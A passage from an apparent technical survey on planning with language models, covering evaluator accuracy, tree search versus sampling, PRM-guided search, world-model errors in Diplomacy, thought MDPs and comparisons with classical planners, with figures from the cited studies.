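Evaluators that only accept or reject plans have a similar problem. Suppose 1% of candidate plans are correct, and the evaluator is right 90% of the time on correct and incorrect plans alike. Out of 10,000 candidates, it accepts 90 of the 100 correct plans and 990 of the 9,900 incorrect ones. Only 90 of the 1,080 accepted plans, or about 8%, are correct. In the blocks problem, only one of the 142 six-action sequences reaches the goal. If a program tried them all, the same evaluator would accept about 14 of the incorrect ones, so an accepted plan would be correct about 6% of the time.

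Sampling more plans doesn't improve these odds. A planner that keeps generating plans until the evaluator accepts one will almost always find one, but it still has only an 8% chance of being correct. For an accepted plan to have a 50% chance of being correct, the evaluator would have to accept fewer than 1% of the incorrect plans.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that false acceptances cap accuracy in this way whatever the computing budget. They studied programs that models wrote for two coding benchmarks whose unit tests check only some of the required behaviour. A model's single-attempt accuracy was closely related to its rate of false acceptances. They conclude that resampling a weak model can't match a single attempt by a strong enough one. When they assumed that a wrong program does some harm, the best number of attempts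 was often below 10. In the 1% example, further sampling adds 11 incorrect plans for each correct one.

### How accurate must an evaluator be?

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, tested how good an evaluator has to be before tree search is worthwhile. They divided a language agent into a generator that proposes steps, a discriminator that scores them and a planning method that uses the scores. The generator, CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries and short Python programs for maths problems. Chen and colleagues compared three planning methods:

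- Re-ranking samples a few complete programs and returns the one with the highest score.
- Iterative correction revises a complete program for up to ten rounds.
- Tree search builds the program one clause or line at a time, in a version of MCTS.

They used the correct answers to simulate discriminators of different accuracy. Each discriminator returned the true score s with a chosen probability, and 1 − s otherwise. Re-ranking improved steadily as accuracy rose. Tree search did worse than the other methods at 80% accuracy and below, and began to beat them at about 90%. It was also at least 10–20 times slower. With CodeLlama-13B as the discriminator on Bird, the harder set of database questions, tree search averaged 296 seconds per question and re-ranking averaged 17.

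The 90% threshold depends on how the simulation made mistakes. It inverted scores, which makes a worthless program look perfect, the worst mistake a discriminator can make. It also made mistakes at random, whereas a real evaluator tends to repeat its mistakes on similar programs.

Real discriminators fell well short at first. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored the correct query above the wrong one in 67% of pairs on Spider, the easier set of database questions, and in 64% on Bird. Chen and colleagues examined 50 of CodeLlama-13B's mistakes on Bird and found that in half of them it had given the higher score to a query that wouldn't run. They then rejected queries that failed to run and gave the discriminator the output of the rest. This raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy to 90% on Spider and 89% on Bird.

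Even then, tree search was not significantly better than re-ranking. With the improved GPT-3.5-Turbo, it answered 66.0% of the Spider questions and 22.7% of the Bird questions, compared with 67.0% and 22.3% for re-ranking. Iterative correction sometimes found the correct query and then replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher. Chen and colleagues looked at 37 Spider questions that iterative correction got wrong and re-ranking got right with their best discriminator, and found that this had happened in 15 of them.

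These models are now old. GPT-4-Turbo already had a pairwise accuracy of 94% on the maths problems, but Chen and colleagues didn't run the searches with it because it was too expensive. Generators and evaluators have both become more accurate since then. But a better generator makes the evaluator's job harder, because its remaining mistakes are probably less obvious.

### Wider searches in mathematics

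Much of the later evidence comes from mathematics. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared independent sampling with beam search guided by a trained evaluator. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one final solution is correct. The table shows how many percentage points of coverage the search gained or lost relative to sampling, using DeepSeekMath 7B on the MATH benchmark. The evaluator was either a value model or a process reward model (PRM).

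| Evaluator | Final solutions | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 3 | Level 5 (hardest) | Level 5, left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Value model | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| PRM | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| PRM | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

The search helped when it could return only one solution but hurt when it could return 32, especially on harder problems. When the search used a value model, Yu and colleagues traced 77–89% of failures to selection errors, in which the value model at some step discarded every partial solution that could still lead to the right answer.

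Coverage favours sampling because it counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 samples is correct, even though someone still has to identify the correct one. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) compares tree search more fairly with best-of-N, which samples complete solutions and uses the PRM's scores to select one. Tree search did no better, although it used more compute. The PRM's scores became less reliable as the reasoning got longer and on problems unlike its training data.

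In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) proved that noisy step scores can lead a search into a dead end, a partial solution that can no longer reach the correct answer. Suppose a good partial solution should score two standard deviations higher than a dead end, and the search keeps only the partial solution with the highest score.

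| Good partial solutions | Dead ends | Chance that a dead end scores highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 33% |
| 1 | 99 | 68% |
| 10 | 90 | 7% |

A wider search is therefore safer if the generator keeps supplying good candidates, and riskier if good candidates stay rare. The risk also accumulates with depth. At a 7% risk per step, only about half of searches are still on track after ten steps. Keeping several candidates at each step lowers the risk, because the search then fails only if all of them are dead ends. The proof assumes that errors are independent and don't grow as the search nears the answer. The second assumption fits poorly with the finding that PRM scores became less reliable with depth.

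### Plans that succeed only inside the model

A planner can also exploit errors in its world model. Ni, Liu and colleagues studied this in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (October 2026) using Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write orders in secret and carry them out simultaneously. They asked language models to predict the next board from the current one and the agent's own orders, so a model also had to anticipate what the other six players would do. In a second version, the prompt included the other players' orders. No real player could see these in advance, but comparing the two versions shows how much of the prediction error comes from not knowing them.

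An agent with a fixed policy played ten rounds inside each model, and Ni and colleagues replayed its orders in the real game engine. A game counted as a success if the agent finished with at least as many supply centres (the territories players fight over) as it started with. When the agent played directly in the engine, it succeeded in 65.0% of 500 games.

| World model | Other players' orders | Success inside the model | Success when replayed |
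|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | Hidden | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-6-Sol | Hidden | 83.6% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | Given | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| GPT-6-Sol | Given | 41.0% | 41.4% |

This gap arose because the models' predictions were too favourable when the other players' orders were hidden. It isn't the optimizer's curse, because the agent didn't choose its orders by their predicted results. The replayed plans also did worse than direct play because the agent couldn't react to the real board, where some of its orders were no longer legal.

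In another experiment, the agent proposed several sets of orders in each round of movement, and a smaller Qwen model predicted the board after each. A program then chose the set with the most predicted supply centres. When the smaller model couldn't see the other players' orders, the predicted gain rose as the number of candidates grew to 32, but the real gain did not. When it could see them, choosing among ten candidates worked almost as well as testing them in the engine. Comparing more plans was therefore useful when the predictions were accurate enough to tell them apart.

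GPT-6-Sol ran with low reasoning effort, and the opponents always followed the same policy, so the exact gaps may not apply elsewhere. But the results show that a much newer model than Chen and colleagues used can still badly overestimate how good its plans are.

### Which remedy reduces which error

An exact goal test prevents false acceptances. In the example where 1% of plans are correct, it would raise the share of accepted plans that are correct from 8% to 100%, and more sampling would then only help. But the test must cover everything the user wants, which the unit tests in the coding benchmarks did not do. It must also check the real result, unlike the test that accepted the simulated circular tower.

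Replanning after real feedback reduces the prediction errors that build up over several steps. Ni and colleagues scored predictions of the board after five rounds by how many units were in the right place. With the other players' orders hidden, Qwen3-8B scored 55 out of 100 when each prediction built on the last one, and 87 when it received the true board before each round. But predicting that nothing will change scores about 82 for a single round, so the improvement is less impressive than it looks. Replanning also can't undo an action the agent has already taken. If the evaluator consistently overrates the same kind of action, the agent can repeat its mistake each time it replans.

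A short horizon reduces both the number of predictions and the number of plans to choose from. In the tree with ten actions per step, looking one step ahead instead of three lowers the apparent value from 0.82 to 0.65, closer to the true value of 0.5. But the planner then relies on the evaluator for everything after that step. For example, a two-action search that counts satisfied goal conditions still buries block A, even with a perfect simulator. The agent can sometimes avoid a chain of predictions by predicting the distant result directly. In data from the betting market Polymarket, Qwen3-8B correctly predicted the direction of a price change over 24 hours 59% of the time with a single forecast and 57% of the time with 24 hourly forecasts.

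Uncertainty penalties reduce the advantage of plans whose scores are unreliable. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each score with a prior estimate by Bayes' rule. If plans of this kind have an average value m, their true values have a standard deviation τ, and the score's error has a standard deviation σ, the adjusted score is

m + τ² / (τ² + σ²) · (score − m)

Suppose m is 0.5 and τ is 0.1. A plan with a score of 0.8 and an error of 0.25 drops to 0.54, while a plan with a score of 0.7 and an error of 0.1 drops only to 0.6 and now ranks first. If all the errors are the same size, the adjustment corrects the forecast but doesn't change the ranking.

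The designer still needs to know how large the errors are. *Robust Search with Uncertainty-Aware Value Models for Language Model Reasoning* (2025) acknowledges that a value model can be confident but wrong, and that uncertainty estimates help little on hard problems where the model performs poorly.

Joo and Klabjan instead penalise a search for keeping partial solutions that resemble one another, since the evaluator is likely to make the same mistake on all of them. Their method maximises

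total score − B · √(sum of the similarities between all pairs)

where each solution also counts as a pair with itself, at a similarity of 1, and B sets the strength of the penalty. For two identical solutions the square root is 2, and for two unrelated ones it is about 1.41. With B at 0.5, the identical pair therefore needs a total score about 0.29 higher to be chosen. On 500 MATH problems with up to 64 solutions in progress, this raised accuracy from 66.4% to 70.2% with one small model and from 76.6% to 78.8% with another. Joo and Klabjan report average relative gains of 17–35%, but these depend mostly on two competition sets of 30 problems each, where one more solved problem can raise a score of 10% by a third.

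Using several independent evaluators reduces the errors they don't share. If a second evaluator scores the winner among the equal plans, its score averages 0.5, which reveals the first evaluator's overestimate. In the example with 1% correct plans, requiring two independent evaluators to accept a plan raises the share of correct ones from 8% to 45%. Requiring three raises it to 88% but also rejects 27% of the correct plans.

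These figures fall sharply if the evaluators wrongly accept the same plans. Suppose 5% of incorrect plans fool every evaluator, and each evaluator still accepts 10% of them overall. The share of correct plans is then about 13% with two evaluators and no higher with three. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) therefore accounts for the correlation between repeated calls to the same verifier when it divides a computing budget between generating answers and checking them. A second language model trained on similar text may repeat many of the first one's mistakes. A program that runs the code or checks the rules of the domain is more likely to fail in different cases, so even an incomplete check of this kind can be a better second evaluator.

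## Models that plan inside their own reasoning

The planners described so far run their search in a program outside the language model. Current reasoning models often work without such a program. Before answering, they write a long chain of thought in which they compare first moves, abandon a plan that fails and check the result.

In a chain of thought about the blocks, a model might write a plan that begins by picking up B and stacking it on C, then write that A is still covered and start again by unstacking C. In the token version of the MDP, each action only adds a token to this text, so the failed attempt stays in the state after the model starts again. The state in the blocks MDP hasn't changed yet, so C is still on A and the hand is empty.

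The model has just chosen to stop examining one plan and examine another, a choice that neither description singles out. That choice is an action in a second MDP, where each state is what the model has worked out so far and each action is a computation.

### An MDP whose actions are computations

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, define this second problem for a reasoner that has to pick one of several options and can first run simulations to learn how good they are:

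- A state is the list of results so far, which starts empty.
- An action is either one more computation or stopping.
- Each computation has a reward of −c and adds its result to the list.
- Stopping has a reward of maxᵢ μᵢ, where μᵢ is the expected value of option i given the results so far.

If the reasoner performs N computations before it stops, the value of its policy is

E[ maxᵢ μᵢ − cN ]

or the quality of the final decision minus the cost of thinking.

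If a planner at the start of the blocks problem knows that one of the two legal actions is worth 0.59 and the other 0.48, but not which is which, choosing at once is worth 0.53 on average. A computation that identifies the better action raises this to 0.59, a gain of about 0.056, so it is worthwhile if the penalty for computing is smaller than that. Hay and colleagues prove that the average number of computations an ideal reasoner performs is at most this gain divided by the penalty per computation, which is fewer than six if the penalty is 0.01.

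A reasoner that judges each computation only by its immediate benefit tends to stop too early. Suppose one plan succeeds half the time, while another has a success rate of either one third or two thirds, each equally likely. After one failed simulation of the second plan, its estimated chance of success is 4/9. One success would raise it only to 1/2, no better than the first plan, so a single further simulation seems worthless. But two successes in a row would raise it to 5/9 and change the decision. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) makes a similar point about decision trees, where the value of expanding one branch depends on whether the reasoner will later expand others.

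UCT doesn't solve this problem. It comes from bandit theory, where every trial of a bad arm loses real reward. A simulation usually takes the same amount of computation whether the simulated plan is good or bad, so UCT runs too few simulations of options that look poor. It also has no rule for when to stop simulating.

### Why a perfect policy would not think

*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) combines both levels in a single model, the thought MDP, which adds thought states and thought actions to an ordinary MDP. At each step the agent either acts, which changes the environment and may earn a reward, or thinks, which changes only its thought state and earns no reward. The discount applies to both kinds of step.

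An optimal policy provably never thinks. If the agent thinks k times before acting, its value is γᵏ times what it would get by taking the same action immediately, where γ is the discount factor. In the blocks problem, one thought before the first action lowers the value from 0.59 to 0.53.

Thinking can still appear during training. Suppose the policy never reaches the goal in its initial thought state, but follows the shortest plan after one thought. At the start, thinking first is worth 0.53, while any action followed by the old policy is worth nothing, so the update selects the thought. In the last state before the goal, stacking A is worth 1 and thinking first only 0.9, so the policy learns to act there without thinking. Further updates spread this to earlier states until the policy no longer thinks. Hanna and Corrado show the same pattern in a row of ten cells. Their general result is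 that an update replaces an action with a thought only if the policy already does better in the thought state that follows.

The proof seems to conflict with Hay and colleagues, whose ideal reasoner often thinks before it chooses, but the two differ in what the agent may know in advance. An optimal policy in a thought MDP can be any function from states to actions, including one that already contains the answer to every problem, but no real network is large enough to store all those answers. The result also depends on the discount factor γ. Language-model training usually sets γ to 1, so extra thoughts don't reduce the return until the model reaches its length limit. If each action gave a reward of −1 and each thought gave 0, the best policy would be to think forever, which is why Hanna and Corrado exclude negative rewards.

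For a reasoning model, the thought state is the text that the verifier ignores, such as everything inside a marked thinking block. To test whether such text raises the value of a state, Hanna and Corrado asked 11 models to add five four-digit numbers. No model exceeded 7.2% accuracy when given only the question. When the prompt also included written working, accuracy ranged from 28.5% to 96.1%. The working contained the correct partial sums, so each model had only one addition left to do. The test therefore shows that the right text helps, but it does not show that the models would have written that text themselves.

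### Training a controller for the search

In *Policy Guided Tree Search for Enhanced LLM Reasoning*, Yang Li (2025) turns the choice of computations into a reinforcement learning problem. A language model writes the reasoning steps, while a small separate network decides what to do with the tree. Its state is the part of the tree explored so far, and it has four kinds of action:

- Expanding adds a step and earns that step's score, minus a cost of 0.1.
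- Branching tries an alternative to the latest step and earns the difference between their scores, minus 0.2.
- Backtracking returns several steps, gives up their scores and earns the score of a new step, minus 0.5.
- Terminating earns a score for the finished answer and has no cost.

Because abandoned steps lose their scores, the controller gains nothing by repeatedly taking and abandoning steps, apart from small effects of discounting. The total still isn't quite the quantity that Hay and colleagues maximise, because it includes scores for intermediate steps as well as for the final answer.

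The table shows accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of maths problems, and the number of tokens used relative to one chain of thought. The token counts for the votes assume that each chain has the same average length.

| Method | MATH | Tokens | GSM8K | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 34.4% | 1 | 83.5% | 1 |
| Majority vote of four chains | 42.2% | About 4 | 87.8% | About 4 |
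| Majority vote of eight chains | 48.2% | About 8 | 89.8% | About 8 |
| Policy-guided search | 41.0% | 5.3 | 85.3% | 1.3 |
| MCTS | 43.8% | 16.3 | 86.1% | 13.3 |

The controller comes close to MCTS in accuracy with far fewer tokens. But on MATH, a vote of four independent chains is slightly more accurate than the controller and uses fewer tokens, and a vote of eight beats MCTS with about half the tokens. On Blocksworld problems with four-step plans, the controller solved 27.6%, one chain 22.4% and MCTS 28.9%. With eight-step plans, all three solved fewer than 7%. This search works on text alone, without a world model like RAP's.

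Li also tried having the language model itself choose each search action. Accuracy on AQUA, another set of maths questions, fell from 60.6% to 55.5%.

### Letting the model direct the search

Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu (2025), in *LLM-First Search*, got better results from a language model in this role. At each state, the program prompts the model to choose whether to continue on the current path or explore elsewhere. If the model chooses to continue, the program prompts it again to score every legal action, then takes the best action and puts the others in a queue. If the model chooses to explore, the program takes the highest-scoring entry from the queue.

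The tasks were the number puzzle Countdown and small-grid Sudoku. The table gives the share of games won, with the MCTS exploration weight set to the best of three values.

| Task | Model | Tree of Thoughts | Best-first search | MCTS | LLM-First Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 5 numbers | GPT-4o | 9% | 49% | 60% | 63% |
| Countdown, 5 numbers | o3-mini | Not tested | 53% | 69% | 71% |
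| Countdown, 7 numbers | GPT-4o | 0% | 11% | 33% | 47% |
| Countdown, 7 numbers | o3-mini | Not tested | 13% | 41% | 79% |
| Sudoku, 4 by 4 | GPT-4o | 54% | 41% | 100% | 97% |
| Sudoku, 4 by 4 | o3-mini | Not tested | 61% | 91% | 97% |
| Sudoku, 6 by 6 | GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Sudoku, 6 by 6 | o3-mini | Not tested | 0% | 4% | 25% |

The main advantage is not having to choose an exploration weight. On the small Sudoku grids with GPT-4o, MCTS won every game with a weight of 0.5 but only 2% of games with a weight of 1.

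Herr and colleagues report token use with a score based on wins per token, which measures how close each method comes to the best one across the tasks. LLM-First Search scored 4.70 with GPT-4o and 7.20 with o3-mini, compared with 3.68 and 5.61 for MCTS. These scores don't measure how many tokens a typical game took.

The model directs this search, while a program lists the legal moves, applies them and restores earlier states. The model doesn't consider how much computation it uses when making decisions, since the search continues until the model wins or runs out of tokens. The comparison doesn't include o3-mini solving a puzzle in one long response, so it doesn't establish whether a reasoning model needs the outside program.

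### Backtracking at equal compute

In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared one long search with many short attempts at the same computing budget. They trained one set of small models on complete records of a depth-first search, including its failures, and another set on only the correct solutions. At test time, the first set searched in a single chain, while the second wrote many independent solutions and a program checked whether any was right.

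Sampling independent solutions worked better than backtracking on Countdown, but worse on hard 9 by 9 Sudoku. On Countdown, the backtracking model had learned to copy the original program's inefficient search order. After training on records that skipped one step, it performed about as well as independent sampling. Reinforcement learning also improved the backtracking model at every budget, while it made the independent-sampling model better on single attempts but worse at finding a solution among many.

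These models had only 17 and 38 million parameters, so we can infer little from the results about the exact trade-off in a frontier model. The program also recognised correct answers perfectly, which favours independent sampling. Still, the experiment shows that writing out a search isn't always the best use of a fixed budget.

### Does the written search choose the move?

A chain of thought can contain a search tree that has little effect on the answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in four-in-a-row, a board game played on a 4-by-9 grid. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, they used GPT-5 to convert 9,696 reasoning traces from 14 models into trees of the moves each model had considered.

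They then tried to predict each move from its tree. One formula passed values up from the deepest positions, assuming that each player would choose the best reply. Another scored only the position immediately after each candidate move. This shallow formula predicted the moves better for every model they fitted, whereas in an earlier study of human players, the deeper kind of formula had fitted better.

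Chen and colleagues also edited the reasoning traces of three models and had them choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the decision in 32% to 60% of turns. When they put back only the paragraphs about the move's immediate effects, this fell to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper analysis as well lowered it by at most another 2.1 percentage points. So the reasoning affected the choice, but mostly through the analysis of immediate effects. However, those paragraphs might repeat conclusions the model reached by looking further ahead, in which case the edit would understate the role of deeper search.

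Training a model to write predictions doesn't guarantee useful ones either. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, found that a model trained on examples of look-ahead learned the format but often invented the future it described. Their remedy begins with earlier training on large numbers of trajectories that include summaries of what happened next. Later, reinforcement learning rewards the model for stating an accurate chance of success q:

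reward = I − (q − I)²

Here I is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A confidence of 0.9 gives a reward of 0.99 after a correct answer and −0.81 after a wrong one. Training with this reward makes the written confidence a better value estimate, but doesn't show that the model uses it to choose its action.

### Values the policy does not use

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested two Qwen models and GPT-OSS-20B in a navigation task and in WebShop. They looked for values in the models' hidden activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output.

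In the navigation task, the agent crosses a 5 by 5 grid and sees only the four neighbouring cells. The researchers defined the value of a move as minus the remaining distance to the goal on the map seen so far, treating unseen cells as free. In WebShop, they defined the value of clicking a product as the average final reward over 40 sampled continuations. They then trained a linear readout, a weighted sum of activations, to rank the available actions by these values and tested it on new cases.

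| Task | Model | Policy right | Readout right | Readout right, policy wrong | Policy right, readout wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% | 97.9% | 58.3% | 1.8% |
| Grid | GPT-OSS-20B | 62.3% | 99.7% | 37.5% | 0.1% |
| Grid | Qwen2.5-32B | 64.2% | 98.2% | 34.2% | 0.2% |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7% | 84.3% | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| WebShop | GPT-OSS-20B | 55.2% | 82.3% | 39.8% | 12.7% |
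| WebShop | Qwen2.5-32B | 49.9% | 80.2% | 39.8% | 9.5% |

When the model chose a worse action, its activations often contained enough information to identify the better one, a gap Luo and colleagues call value-policy dissociation. The readout from these activations also did well where a detour was necessary and a straight-line estimate failed.

A successful readout doesn't prove that the model calculated a value. The researchers trained the readout on values they had computed themselves, and it may have combined other facts, such as the positions of walls, into a ranking that the model never used. They therefore changed the activations to see whether the model's choices would change accordingly. Changes along the readout's direction had small and inconsistent effects, while changes based on how activations normally differ between high-value and low-value actions worked better, especially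 in later layers.

Using the readout to choose the direction of these changes raised grid success from 14% to 30% for the smaller Qwen model and from 59% to 68% for the larger one. The larger model's average WebShop reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452. Part of the improvement comes from information about good actions that the readout gained in training.

Any agent that acts in an MDP has a value function in the mathematical sense, because its policy has some expected return from every state. A lookup table with the right action for each of the 22 block states has the same value function as an optimal planner, although it calculates no values. Changing the goal to C on A would distinguish the two, because a planner would find new actions while the table would keep building the old tower. The stronger claim that a language model plans by value requires evidence that the model estimates the results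 of its options and that these estimates affect its choice, not just a good plan or an MDP that describes its behaviour well.

### Reasoning models against classical planners

Reasoning models have become competitive with dedicated planning programs. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared the two on 360 new tasks from eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The language models used no tools, and VAL checked every plan. In a second test, random strings replaced all the names.

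| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA, a classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Developers have since released stronger models. Results varied by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more Blocksworld tasks than Scorpion Maidu (34 of 45 versus 29) but fewer tasks about planetary rovers (16 of 45 versus 31).

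In its Blocksworld reasoning, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. For the three blocks, this procedure gives the shortest plan without comparing alternatives, so solving large problems is not evidence of a large internal search. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro kept producing near-optimal plans on Blocksworld and related graph problems at sizes where LAMA and an optimal A* planner failed. Gemini's reasoning grew only in proportion to the number of steps, which also suggests it was breaking the problem into parts instead of searching every combination.

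These comparisons did not use equal compute. The classical planners had one processor core, 8 GiB of memory and 30 minutes per task, and solved some tasks in seconds. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models used orders of magnitude more energy.

Searches built around a language model can also require a lot of computation. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), Tree of Thoughts used about 31,000 tokens per episode with GPT-4o, compared with 1,400 for a direct answer. More calls don't necessarily help. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) reports that basic Tree of Thoughts solved no Blocksworld problem until the researchers extended its prompts. Splitting the generation of actions into separate calls made the results worse, probably because each extra call was another chance for a mistake.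 Wei and colleagues conclude that published tree-search results can't currently be compared fairly, since many papers don't report how much computation their verifiers use. The controlled comparison by Qin and colleagues avoids this problem but covers only very small models.

### When to keep the planner outside

An outside planner keeps an exact record of the state and can reject an illegal action as soon as the model proposes it. With complete rules and enough time and memory, it can also show that no plan exists. A model that plans in a chain of thought has to rebuild the state from its own text, and even long and careful reasoning may end in an invalid plan. The outside planner's advantages matter most when mistakes have serious consequences and someone can write down the rules.

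The case against an outside planner is strongest when nobody can list all the possible actions in advance. A program that plans holidays, for example, can't ask the traveller to change the dates unless its designer included that action. Even in Blocksworld, a program limited to expanding, branching and backtracking has no action for working out that every block can go on the table first. A model that reasons freely can work this out once and skip the search. It can also start from an informal request, although Corrêa and colleagues gave their models the same formal descriptions as the planners.

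A program can check the finished plan without controlling the reasoning behind it. VAL did this in the tests, so an invalid plan never counted as a success. But a checker can't find a plan the model missed or show that none exists, and Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 tasks unsolved. Also running a classical planner would solve some of these. Taking the better result from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu in each domain gives 279 solved tasks, so an agent that tried both on every task would solve at least that many.
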